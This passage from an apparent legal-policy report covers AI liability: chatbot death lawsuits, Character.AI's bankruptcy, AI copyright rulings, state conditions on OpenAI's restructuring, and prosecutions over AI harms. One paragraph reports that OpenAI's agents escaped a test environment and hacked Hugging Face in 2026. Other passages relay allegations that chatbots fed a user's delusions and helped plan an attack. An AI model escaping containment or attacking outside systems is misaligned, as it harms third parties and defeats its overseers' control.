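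Coordination covers only California's state courts. In April 2026, Richard Seeborg, a federal judge in the state, refused to dismiss or pause a suit against OpenAI over a man who killed his mother and then himself, deaths in which ChatGPT allegedly played a role. He ruled that state proceedings about the same deaths would not resolve every claim (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026)). State and federal courts could therefore reach different conclusions about the same conversation history.

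### Changes to the products

The companies changed their chatbots long before any court could have required it. Character.AI added pop-ups that direct users to mental health resources. When it ended open-ended conversations for users under 18, it offered them a tool for making stories and videos. Meta had also barred minors from its AI characters by February 2026. That month, Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* (2026) described an industry under pressure from both lawsuits and legislators.

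OpenAI published a post about users in crisis on the day the Raines sued. The post acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, which was close to what the family alleged. A month later, the company introduced parental controls. Parents who link their account to their teenager's can set quiet hours and turn off features such as memory and image generation, and OpenAI may alert them if it detects signs of acute distress. The controls don't help teenagers whose parents don't know about them. In January 2026, the company began estimating users' ages from their behavior and applying stricter settings to accounts that seemed to belong to minors, which partly fills that gap.

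OpenAI also retrained its models to handle these conversations better. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations in a given week with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The estimate does not show that ChatGPT made any of them worse, and many may have found it helpful. But plaintiffs can now cite it as proof that OpenAI knew the size of the problem, and other developers may conclude that it is safer not to measure how often their users have such conversations.

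The timing of OpenAI's post suggests that the Raine case immediately affected at least what the company was willing to say. The later changes are harder to attribute to the lawsuits because they overlapped with the FTC's inquiry and pressure from the states. The complaints did give officials their facts, by quoting months of a teenager's private conversations with a chatbot, which few people outside these families had seen before.

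Voluntary changes are also easy to reverse. Weeks after OpenAI introduced parental controls, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would relax restrictions on adults that it had adopted out of concern for users' mental health. None of the death cases has yet led to a public order about how a chatbot must behave. The closest order in the private suits covered a single account. In April 2026 a California judge temporarily ordered OpenAI to keep blocking a man it had already suspended from ChatGPT, after his ex-girlfriend said the chatbot had fed his delusions about her and helped him harass her (Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026)).

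Statutes have made some of the changes more durable. California and New York now require companies that offer companion chatbots to tell users they are talking to a machine and to maintain protocols for preventing harm. California also lets injured users sue over violations. A model bill written by consumer groups would go further and classify chatbots as products. Lawmakers in Arizona and Vermont had introduced versions of it by February 2026. In a state that enacted the bill, the law would defeat OpenAI's argument that its chatbot is a service, without a court ruling on the question.

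One of the newest California cases tests whether the changes have been enough. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026, about seven months after OpenAI introduced parental controls. His family alleges that ChatGPT drew him into dark philosophical conversations he had not asked for, and did not end the conversation or alert anyone when he talked about suicide. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, says he had no history of mental health problems. OpenAI can no longer tell a jury that nobody foresaw this kind of harm, so it will have to defend the safeguards it built after being warned.

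### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. It told the court that high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", had left it unable to generate enough cash (Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026)). Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" (CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*). Investors had valued the company at $1 billion in 2023, but it listed assets of $50 million to $100 million when it filed.

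The lawsuits alone do not explain Character.AI's failure. The company was competing with ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, and running a chatbot for a large audience is expensive. It had also barred teenagers from its main feature. The lawsuits probably hastened that decision, so some of their cost to the company may have come from lost users rather than legal bills.

A bankruptcy filing automatically halts private suits against the company. Families and others with injury claims become unsecured creditors, who share whatever remains after secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy are paid. Any settlement money the company still owed when it filed would be treated the same way. Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a license to some of Character.AI's intellectual property, and to have former Character.AI employees it had hired help with the transition. In early December, Character.AI announced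 that a buyer had won the platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. Buyers in these sales usually take the business free of old claims.

Those sums are small compared with the possible liabilities. The $375 million penalty that a New Mexico jury assessed against Meta would have been at least several times the value of everything Character.AI owned. The threat of a large verdict deters a company less once the amount exceeds what the company has, because its owners can't lose more than they put in. A start-up with little money and a risky product may therefore be harder to deter than a rich competitor, which economists call the judgment-proof problem.

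The people who took the original risk on Character.AI were largely paid before the legal costs arrived. In 2024 Google paid a reported $2.7 billion to license the company's technology and bring back its founders, and much of that money went to shareholders. Setzer had died several months before the deal, and his mother sued two months after it.

Conway's decision to keep Google in the Garcia case looks more important because bankruptcy does not normally protect a company's partners. In a 2024 case about the opioid maker Purdue Pharma, the Supreme Court held that a bankruptcy plan cannot wipe out claims against people or companies that are not themselves bankrupt unless the claimants consent. Families who have not settled can still pursue Google if they can show that it helped build the product. Bankruptcy automatically halts families' suits against the bankrupt company, but not state suits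 that enforce public safety or consumer law. Kentucky could therefore keep seeking an order against Character.AI, though it would have to seek any money through the bankruptcy alongside other creditors.

The bankruptcy is therefore a strong warning to small companies that want to survive, but founders who expect to sell early have little reason to heed it. OpenAI, by contrast, has enough money for plaintiffs to collect a large verdict, but it can also afford to contest one for years.

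### Two judges on training and fair use

Copyright owners have an advantage over bereaved families because federal law lets them claim damages within a fixed range for each work without proving their losses. But the law also gives developers a powerful defense in fair use, which allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for the work. A use is "transformative" if it does something new with the material.

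In June 2025, two judges of the federal court for northern California applied this test to language models within two days of each other. Both ruled that training on books was fair use on the evidence before them, but they disagreed on nearly all the issues that would decide the next case.

Judge William Alsup ruled first, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a suit brought by three authors. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. It later bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. Alsup found the training highly transformative and compared the model to a reader who learns to write from other people's books. The authors had not claimed that Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, gave users copies of their work, but they feared it would help produce a flood of competing books. Alsup answered that teaching schoolchildren to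 write well would do the same, and that copyright does not protect authors from that kind of competition.

Alsup ruled separately on how Anthropic had obtained the books. He found that scanning books it had paid for was fair use, because this only replaced a paper copy with a digital one, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. Anthropic had kept the pirated files even when it decided not to train on them, so he reasoned that training could not justify keeping them. He ordered a trial on the pirated library.

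Judge Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta* two days later. Thirteen authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman, had sued Meta for training its Llama models on books from pirate sites. Chhabria criticized Alsup's comparison of training to teaching schoolchildren to write, because one person with a language model can produce countless competing works in very little time. He thought these works could dilute the market for human authors' work so badly that training without permission would be illegal in many cases. Meta won because these authors had presented almost no evidence of dilution. They had argued mainly that Llama could reproduce their text, which it could do only in tiny fragments, and that they had lost license fees for training, a loss that both judges refused to count.

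Chhabria was the more lenient of the two on piracy. He held that the downloads should be judged together with the training they were for, and that their source did not settle whether they were lawful. He left open a narrower claim that Meta had shared pieces of the pirated files with other people while downloading them.

The disagreement leaves developers without a course that satisfies both judges, and neither ruling binds any other judge. Alsup's reasoning allows a company to train on a book if it buys one copy, but under Chhabria's, the purchase does not help if the model's output then drives the book's author out of the market.

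Alsup's view fits better with older copyright law, which protects a novel from copies and close imitations but not from better or cheaper novels. Chhabria's better describes what is new about the technology, but it depends on evidence that is hard to gather. An author would have to show that sales fell because of AI-generated books, and that the defendant's use of copyrighted works was to blame. Chhabria expected AI-generated books to hurt famous novelists less than writers whose books readers treat as interchangeable.

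### What Anthropic paid, and for what

Anthropic had won on training but still faced a trial that could have ruined it. In July 2025 Alsup let the three authors represent everyone whose books were in the pirated library and met certain conditions, the most important being prompt registration with the US Copyright Office. The conditions and the removal of duplicates reduced seven million files to about 482,000 works.

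Copyright law sets damages of $750 to $30,000 per work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. For 482,000 works, the minimum comes to about $360 million and the maximum to about $72 billion. Anthropic settled in September for $1.5 billion, about four times the minimum and 2% of the maximum. That is roughly $3,100 per work before lawyers' fees. Authors usually share the payment with their publishers, and those who never registered their books get nothing.

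The settlement was large compared with the price of the books but small compared with Anthropic's value. At an assumed $20 a copy, Anthropic could have bought the 482,000 books for less than $10 million, and the settlement cost it more than 150 times as much. But investors valued the company at $183 billion that month, and the settlement was less than 1% of that. At about $3,000 a book, it was also less than the rate in a deal that HarperCollins, a large publisher, offered its authors in 2024, under which a technology company paid $5,000 a title to train on a book for three years.

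The lesson for developers is to pay for a lawful copy, record where each file came from, and not keep pirated files in case they prove useful. Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated files but, unlike Everalbum under the FTC's order, did not have to delete any model. The settlement covers only past conduct, so it gives Anthropic no permission for the future, and it excludes claims about what Claude writes.

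Alsup gave the settlement preliminary approval in September 2025, and a decision on final approval was still to come in 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Will Continue to Dominate California IP Litigation in 2026* (2025). By settling, Anthropic gave up its chance to have an appeals court review either the piracy ruling or the decision to let so many authors sue together. Developers now treat pirated books as too risky to use because of one trial judge's opinion, which another judge in the same court partly rejected within two days.

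### Copyright cases after Bartz

In December 2025 the journalist John Carreyrou and five other writers opted out of the Bartz settlement, which they considered too low, and sued six AI companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, on their own behalf. They seek up to $150,000 per work from each company and argue that class settlements let developers resolve valuable claims cheaply. Music publishers already suing Anthropic over song lyrics used evidence from Bartz to file a second case in January 2026, which accused the company of downloading songbooks from pirate sites. They listed more than 20,000 songs, so damages at the statutory maximum would exceed $3 billion.

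The publishers' first case could produce the next important ruling on AI training. Judge Eumi Lee questioned both sides about fair use for nearly five hours, according to the litigation tracker ChatGPT Is Eating the World. Lyrics are a harder test for Anthropic than novels were, because they are short enough for a model to reproduce whole and publishers already license them to websites. The owners of some Elvis Presley songs have since sued Anthropic too. Theirs was the eighth AI music case their law firm had brought within a year.

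Other plaintiffs have challenged what the models write, which the Bartz authors did not. In October 2025 Judge Sidney Stein, in New York, let authors proceed with a claim that ChatGPT's answers infringe their books. He relied on two answers about George R.R. Martin's novels, which he thought a jury could find substantially similar to the originals (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Can't Nix Claims ChatGPT Outputs Infringe Copyrights* (2025)). This theory avoids the dispute between Alsup and Chhabria, since a developer that trained lawfully on a book it had bought could still be liable for a summary that follows the plot too closely. A developer can respond by filtering the model's answers, which costs far less than retraining it.

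Appeals have come slowly. Chhabria's ruling left part of the Kadrey case unfinished, and a party normally cannot appeal until a case ends. The first appeal about AI training involved a different kind of product, a legal search tool that Ross Intelligence built by copying summaries of court decisions from a competitor, the publisher Thomson Reuters. A federal judge in Delaware rejected Ross's fair use defense in February 2025, and the Third Circuit heard its appeal that December. Ross's tool did not generate text, so even after a clear ruling against Ross, a developer like Anthropic could still argue that a language model does something more transformative. According to the same tracker's summary of Anthropic's share prospectus, the company relies on a good-faith belief in fair use on a novel issue.

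## The conditions Delaware and California set on OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit corporation, which later gave Delaware and California power over it that they lacked over its main competitors. A charity must use its property for its stated purpose. The people it is meant to benefit usually can't sue if it doesn't, so state attorneys general act for them. OpenAI's stated purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work, benefits all of humanity.

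Delaware had authority over the restructuring because OpenAI incorporated there, and California because OpenAI operates there. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, who in this case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's charity statute also covers out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets in California.

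### From the first plan to the agreements

By 2024, OpenAI did most of its work through a for-profit subsidiary that its nonprofit controlled. That year it proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on 9 October 2024 and later hired the investment bank Moelis to analyze the transaction. On 6 December, the office of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sent OpenAI a letter asking how it planned to move assets out of the nonprofit. Bonta's office pointed out that OpenAI's articles of incorporation "irrevocably dedicated" those assets to charity, according to Piedmont Exedra's *California attorney general is investigating OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company*.

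Control of the business was itself a valuable asset, because buyers normally pay extra for it. The Markup (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen put the premium at $30 billion or more. If the nonprofit gave up control for less, it would in effect be giving charitable property to investors.

OpenAI dropped the plan in May 2025, after what Jennings's office called "engagement and prompting" from the two attorneys general. It proposed instead to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter, and to leave the nonprofit in control. Later that month, in a letter to Bonta, OpenAI (2025) said it was complying fully with the law and rejected a petition from critics asking him to intervene. The law of the state of incorporation normally governs a company's internal affairs, so the petition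 had also raised the question of how far California's authority over a Delaware corporation extended, and the agreements did not answer it.

The states had leverage because even an unsuccessful lawsuit could have delayed OpenAI's funding. Half of a planned $40 billion investment from SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, depended on the restructuring.

OpenAI and California reached their agreement on 27 October 2025, and Delaware announced a "Statement of No Objection" the next day. Both states agreed not to oppose the restructuring if OpenAI met certain conditions, but neither formally approved it. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new company, slightly less than Microsoft's 27%.

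### What the agreements require

The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is a contract between Bonta's office and OpenAI. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, whose jurisdiction OpenAI accepted. The contract sets no penalty for a breach, so the state would have to ask a judge to order compliance. Its terms apply only to the parties, so users and employees have no obvious way to enforce them. In Delaware, Jennings could sue on behalf of the nonprofit's beneficiaries. Her office's published list of conditions is shorter than California's but covers most of the same subjects.

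The foundation controls the company through a special class of shares. While it holds them, only the foundation's board can appoint the company's directors, and the board can also remove them. The company needs the foundation's written consent to change its mission, sell major assets or give other shareholders a vote on directors. If the company ignored these rights, the foundation or either attorney general could sue. A breach would be fairly easy to spot, because new directors and charter amendments are hard to keep secret. But the foundation's board can give up the special shares, and the states cannot veto that decision.

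On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, whereas directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation ordinarily balance the public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. Either attorney general could try to enforce this restriction, but a breach would be very hard to detect. The California agreement doesn't define what counts as a safety issue. Directors who rejected an expensive precaution could also argue that the mission required speed, because a laboratory that falls behind has less say in how the technology develops. To prove that money was the real reason, a state would probably need board minutes, internal messages or a whistleblower.

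The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order measures to reduce risk and can halt a release even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. California also required a contract between the foundation and the company that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety decisions. The committee's chair, initially the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not be a director of the company but can attend all its board meetings.

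If the company released a model against the committee's orders, the foundation could sue under that contract, and the states could sue under their agreements. Kolter would presumably find out quickly, but California's text doesn't require him to tell the state. It also doesn't specify when the committee must use its power, so a committee that never stopped a release could be failing badly at its job without breaching any specific term.

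California must receive 21 days' written notice before the foundation consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a reduction in the foundation's rights as a shareholder, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. Bonta's office can hire experts to review a proposal and charge the foundation for them. The agreement does not let the attorney general block a transaction himself, but three weeks is enough time to ask a judge to block it. California must also receive advance notice of material changes to the safety committee's authority, and Delaware must receive advance notice of significant governance changes. If OpenAI failed to give notice, the states might learn of a change only after it had taken effect.

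For continuing oversight, senior company staff must be available to meet California officials every quarter, and members of one of the foundation's committees must be available twice a year. The company must also publish a yearly report on its progress toward the mission. Bonta's office can easily check whether a meeting took place or a report was published, but it is harder to tell whether OpenAI omitted anything important. The company must provide "timely information about its operations", but no clause expressly requires it to report a security incident.

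### Objections to the terms

Much of the criticism concerns the overlap between the two boards. When the states announced their agreements, nearly all the foundation's directors also served on the company's board, so largely the same people supervised and ran the company. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Weissman called the nonprofit's control "illusory" and said there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit's board did fire Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, but he returned within days and most of the directors who had removed him left, which if anything supports Weissman's point.

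Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, was suing to stop the restructuring. His lead lawyer, Marc Toberoff, said the attorneys general could not "sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct through a hastily arranged deal" (Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025)). The complaint about haste is weak, because Delaware's review took more than a year and California's about a year and a half.

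A better objection is that two state offices and one company worked out the terms in private, and that California had interests of its own. Six of the nine introductory clauses in California's agreement are about OpenAI's ties to the state or the jobs, tax revenue and other benefits it brings. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta listed OpenAI's commitment to stay in California among the concessions he won, alongside safety and the protection of charitable assets. Keeping the headquarters there helps preserve the state's authority, but California may later be reluctant to threaten a large employer it has just persuaded to stay.

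The agreements also cover only one frontier developer. Anthropic has been a for-profit company from the start, and Google and Meta are ordinary corporations, so charity law gives the states no similar power over their AI work. If OpenAI's safety committee stopped a dangerous model, a competitor could still release a similar one. OpenAI's year of negotiations with two attorneys general also gives founders a good reason not to start a new laboratory as a charity.

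Supporters can reply that no other American authority appears to have gotten a frontier developer to accept comparable duties by October 2025. The FTC's orders against Everalbum and Rite Aid concerned facial recognition, and private suits over chatbots had produced no public order about when a company may release a model. Chris Coons, a Democratic senator from Delaware, welcomed the agreement for keeping a nonprofit in control while leaving the company flexible enough to compete (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI*, 2025).

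Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had campaigned against the restructuring, counted 20 concessions. In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), it called the result "a substantial improvement" on the original proposal, though still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. The coalition considered the rule that directors must put the mission above shareholders' interests in safety decisions most important. That rule is hard to police from outside, but it gives a dissenting director a legal argument that directors of most companies do not have.

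### The first year under the agreements

On 6 April 2026, weeks before a trial in Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, urged both attorneys general to investigate "improper and anti-competitive behavior" by Musk. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026), Kwon wrote that Musk had repeatedly tried to take control of the nonprofit for personal gain. The attorneys general protect charitable assets, so they have reason to care about a hostile attempt to take over a charity. But OpenAI was also inviting them to take its side against a competitor, months after they had promised to hold the company to account.

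The foundation had a year to ensure that at least two of its directors, including Kolter, did not also sit on the company's board. On 9 September 2026, seven weeks before the deadline, it appointed Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher. California's text calls for a "current" director, which on a strict reading might exclude a newcomer. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical campaign website that grades OpenAI's compliance, nevertheless accepts that his appointment met the requirement. It objects that the other nine of the foundation's eleven directors still serve on both boards, including two finance executives who joined in July.

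The same critics accuse OpenAI's leaders of self-dealing, pointing to a $20 billion contract that OpenAI signed with the chipmaker Cerebras about two months after the California agreement. Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all held shares in Cerebras. The California agreement requires "robust" conflict-of-interest policies but doesn't say what they must prohibit. It also requires most of the company's directors to be independent, but lets its board decide who qualifies.

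Some of the critics' claims go beyond the agreement's text. No clause obliges the foundation to staff and fund the safety committee properly, though *OpenAI Report Card* states that the agreement does. If the committee lacks staff, however, the foundation can get them from the company, because it can demand the company's employees and technology free of charge when it reasonably needs them for its mission. If the two disagree, the foundation's board decides.

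The 2026 elections for attorney general in both states could also affect how closely the states supervise OpenAI. *AI money floods into Delaware's race for AG* (Baker, 2026) reports that a new political group with links to the AI industry paid for a burst of advertising in Delaware's Democratic primary. California's agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing, so a change of attorney general does not cancel it, but a successor could choose not to enforce it.

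In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The safety committee's power to halt a release was of little use because the agents ran on experimental models that OpenAI had not released. But the committee also has authority over how OpenAI develops models, so it could have demanded stricter controls on testing. The hack alone does not prove a breach of the agreements. A state would have to show, for example, that directors had put financial interests ahead of the mission when they decided how to secure the tests.

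Both states opened investigations. California served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Delaware had served one by early November, according to Baker's *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (2026). Attorneys general can issue subpoenas without an agreement like the 2025 one, so these steps are little evidence of whether its terms work.

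The subpoenaed documents could still affect the agreements, because Bonta agreed not to object on the condition that OpenAI's information was accurate and complete, and he reserved all his other rights. If they show that OpenAI misdescribed its safety practices in 2025, California could argue that it is no longer bound by its promise not to object. Undoing the restructuring would be drastic now that investors have relied on it, so the state would more likely use the threat of doing so to negotiate stricter terms.

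California has so far taken a different route. It sued over the hack in November 2026. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the foundation as a defendant but relies on the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance, which the state could also use against a developer that was never a charity.

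## Prosecutors and city attorneys: self-driving cars, fake nude images and shootings

OpenAI agreed to Delaware's and California's conditions. Prosecutors can charge a company without its agreement, but criminal cases are much harder to prove than civil ones. No American jury appears to have convicted an AI developer over what its system did. Local officials have still influenced who is held responsible for harm involving AI, through civil suits, investigations and sometimes a decision not to charge.

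### The Uber death in Arizona

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel as the safety driver, an employee who watches the road and takes over if the software fails. Video from inside the car showed her looking down repeatedly, and police found that her phone had been streaming a television show. Vasquez said she had only been listening to it.

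The county attorney for Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had worked with Uber on a campaign against drunk driving, so the office passed the case to neighboring Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest. In March 2019 the Yavapai county attorney, Sheila Polk, wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part. Her short letter did not explain why. She sent the question of Vasquez's responsibility back to Maricopa County, where a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

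Federal accident investigators published their full findings in November 2019, eight months after Polk's letter. The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian because its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had disabled the car's factory-installed emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, and it had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. The investigators gave Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor supervision of its safety drivers among the contributing factors.

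Arizona had no statute assigning criminal responsibility when a test car drove itself. Two county offices decided the question for this crash by applying an ordinary homicide law to the driver and declining to charge the company. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide to criminal liability for lawyers, cites the outcome as a sign that the makers of autonomous technology are hard to prosecute unless they foresaw a danger or ignored a known one. That is probably right, but Uber arguably did one or the other in its choices about braking and staffing. Vasquez was easier to prosecute because a camera had recorded her mistake, while Uber's mistakes were spread among engineers and managers over many months. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in Vasquez's position a "moral crumple zone", who takes the blame for a system she only partly controls.

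A decision not to charge sets no binding precedent, so another prosecutor could have treated the next crash differently. Los Angeles County prosecutors made much the same choice after a Tesla using its Autopilot driver-assistance system ran a red light in 2019 and killed two people. They charged the driver, who received probation, and did not charge Tesla. Their case against the driver was stronger than Arizona's because Autopilot only assists a person who is still legally driving.

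This approach doesn't work for a car with nobody in it. In October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet in San Francisco after another driver knocked her into its path. Federal prosecutors brought a criminal case against Cruise over a report to regulators that left out the dragging, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. Because prosecutors could identify people who had written the misleading report, they didn't have to decide whether anyone was criminally responsible for the car's driving.

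Uber changed its practices well before the criminal case ended. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash, and when the company resumed testing in Pittsburgh that December, it put two employees in each car. The charging decisions mattered more for safety drivers, who learned they could face prison for failing to catch a software error.

### Fake nude images

San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, chose a civil suit, which requires less proof than a prosecution. In August 2024 he sued the operators of 16 websites that used AI to turn ordinary photographs of women and girls into realistic nude images. His office counted more than 200 million visits to the sites in the first half of that year. He sued on behalf of the people of California under the state's Unfair Competition Law, alleging violations of state and federal laws against fake pornography, intimate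 images published without consent and sexual images of children.

By June 2025, ten of the sites had closed or stopped serving California. One operator, Briver, agreed to pay $100,000 and never run such a site again. This was a good result for a city law office facing operators in several countries, some of whom it couldn't identify, but it was limited. A site that blocks Californians can keep its customers in the other 49 states, and an operator who closes one site can open another under a new name. Briver's settlement also did not establish that making such a tool is illegal.

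The sites were an easier target than Rytr's review generator because they advertised that they could undress people in photographs. Manhattan's district attorney, Alvin Bragg, has gone further by seizing websites that used AI to imitate celebrities, according to CBS News' *Manhattan district attorney announces AI crackdown with seizure of deepfake websites*. Seizure is faster than a lawsuit if the authorities can get control of the web address.

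Congress acted on the same problem nine months after Chiu sued. The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Offenders face up to two years in prison, or three if the victim is a child. Since May 2026, platforms that host users' posts have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, and the FTC can seek penalties if they don't.

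Senators introduced the bill two months before Chiu sued, so his suit did not prompt the statute. Teenage girls in Texas and New Jersey had already campaigned over fake images that classmates made of them. His approach is not redundant now that the statute exists, because the statute punishes people who publish images and regulates platforms that host them. A website that delivers a fake image privately to one customer may neither publish nor host it. San Francisco's legal theory covers the business that made the image, and it currently depends on state law.

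Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, a chatbot from the major AI developer xAI, to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted many of the results publicly. In January 2026, 35 attorneys general wrote to xAI. According to Kelley Drye's *AG Chronicles* (2026), a law firm newsletter, they acknowledged that other AI platforms had similar problems and that users shared the blame, but argued that Grok "merits special attention", citing evidence that it had promoted and facilitated the creation and public spread of the images.

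The letter itself probably didn't change Grok much, since xAI had already announced limits on editing photographs of real people after regulators in several countries and California's attorney general opened inquiries. But the letter contained a useful argument for later cases. Grok is a general-purpose chatbot with many lawful uses, so the attorneys general could not treat it as a tool for abuse, as Chiu had treated the 16 websites. They focused instead on how xAI had designed and promoted one feature, and a court can examine that conduct without condemning the whole product.

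### Florida's investigation of OpenAI

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University. Prosecutors charged a student, Phoenix Ikner, with murder and intend to seek the death penalty. On 21 April 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into whether OpenAI shared responsibility, as Schneider (2026) reported in *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI to see if ChatGPT is responsible*. State prosecutors had read Ikner's conversations with ChatGPT. Investigators say the chatbot answered questions that helped him plan the attack.

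Uthmeier's theory is that OpenAI was complicit under Florida's aiding and abetting law. "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder," he said in his office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026).

A jury would need to find that the defendant had "a conscious intent that the criminal act be done", according to the standard instruction quoted in a decision of the Florida District Courts of Appeal (2013). It would also need to find that the defendant did or said something that was meant to, and did, encourage, assist or advise the person who committed the crime.

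ChatGPT's answers may well have assisted the gunman, though a defense lawyer would dispute that they were OpenAI's own words. Intent would be much harder to prove. The law does not recognize a chatbot as having intentions, and nothing public suggests that any OpenAI employee knew of Ikner before the shooting, let alone wanted it to happen. Uthmeier ignores this difficulty when he compares ChatGPT to a person, because a person who gave those answers might have understood and shared the gunman's purpose. Federal judges have sometimes let juries combine what several employees of a company knew, but it would be much stranger to attribute to a company a purpose that no single employee held.

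Prosecutors have faced this problem with older technology. In *People v. Lauria*, a 1967 California case described in the Daily Journal's *Who's guilty when AI helps kill*, Lauria owned a telephone answering service and knew that some of his customers were prostitutes who used it to take clients' calls. The appeals court held that his knowledge alone did not prove that he meant to further their business. It left open whether a supplier's knowledge might be enough when the crime is a serious felony, such as murder. But OpenAI, unlike Lauria, apparently did not know which of its customers were breaking the law.

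Just Security compares two later federal cases. In 2014, the government charged the delivery company FedEx with conspiring with illegal online pharmacies. Officials had warned FedEx repeatedly, but it handled the pharmacies' parcels like anyone else's, and prosecutors dropped the case four days into the trial. In the second case, managers of the classified advertising website Backpage had edited prostitution advertisements to disguise them, coached advertisers on getting past moderators and built the business around that trade. Two pleaded guilty, and a jury convicted three others. The guide concludes that intent is easier to infer when the help is detailed, when it mainly benefits criminals and when a company has designed its service around them.

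On the first of these points, ChatGPT is closer to Backpage than to FedEx, because it composes an answer to each user's question, while FedEx carried sealed boxes. On the other two, OpenAI has a strong defense, since it offers the same chatbot to hundreds of millions of people who mostly use it lawfully. It also tries to block violent uses, and even a badly designed safeguard is evidence that the company doesn't want crimes to succeed.

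A charge of recklessness or negligence would not require proof that anyone wanted the shooting. Law professors told AFP that these were the most plausible charges, according to The Star's *Can ChatGPT be charged in a murder?* (2026). Recklessness means consciously ignoring a serious risk. Recklessness and negligence charges are often misdemeanors, though in Florida causing a death by culpable negligence can be manslaughter, a felony. Prosecutors would still have to show that OpenAI's failure caused the deaths, even though the gunman chose to shoot.

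The best-known precedent for a charge of this kind against a manufacturer is Indiana's prosecution of Ford for reckless homicide after three people died in a fire involving the fuel tank of a Ford Pinto. Prosecutors argued that executives had known of the defect and left it in place to save money, but the jury found Ford not guilty. The case established that a state could put a manufacturer on trial for a dangerous design, and it gave later prosecutors an example of how much evidence a jury might want.

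Matthew Tokson, a professor at the University of Utah, thought a compelling case would probably need internal documents showing that OpenAI had recognized the risk and not taken it seriously enough. Ramsden and Loring (2026) suggest in *Florida Weighs Criminal Liability for Developers* that Uthmeier is looking for a record like the one New Mexico used against Meta, which showed that the company carried on despite repeated internal warnings. The New Mexico case was civil, so it had a lower standard of proof than a criminal case would.

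The subpoena's published list covers less than such a case would need. The subpoena demands OpenAI's policies and training materials on threats of violence, self-harm and reporting crimes to the police, from March 2024 to April 2026. It also demands a list of ChatGPT's employees and company management charts for three dates, including the day of the shooting. These could help prosecutors work out who was responsible for which decisions. But the published list doesn't include emails, safety test results or internal warnings, which would be the most likely sources of proof of recklessness. Florida may have asked for them since.

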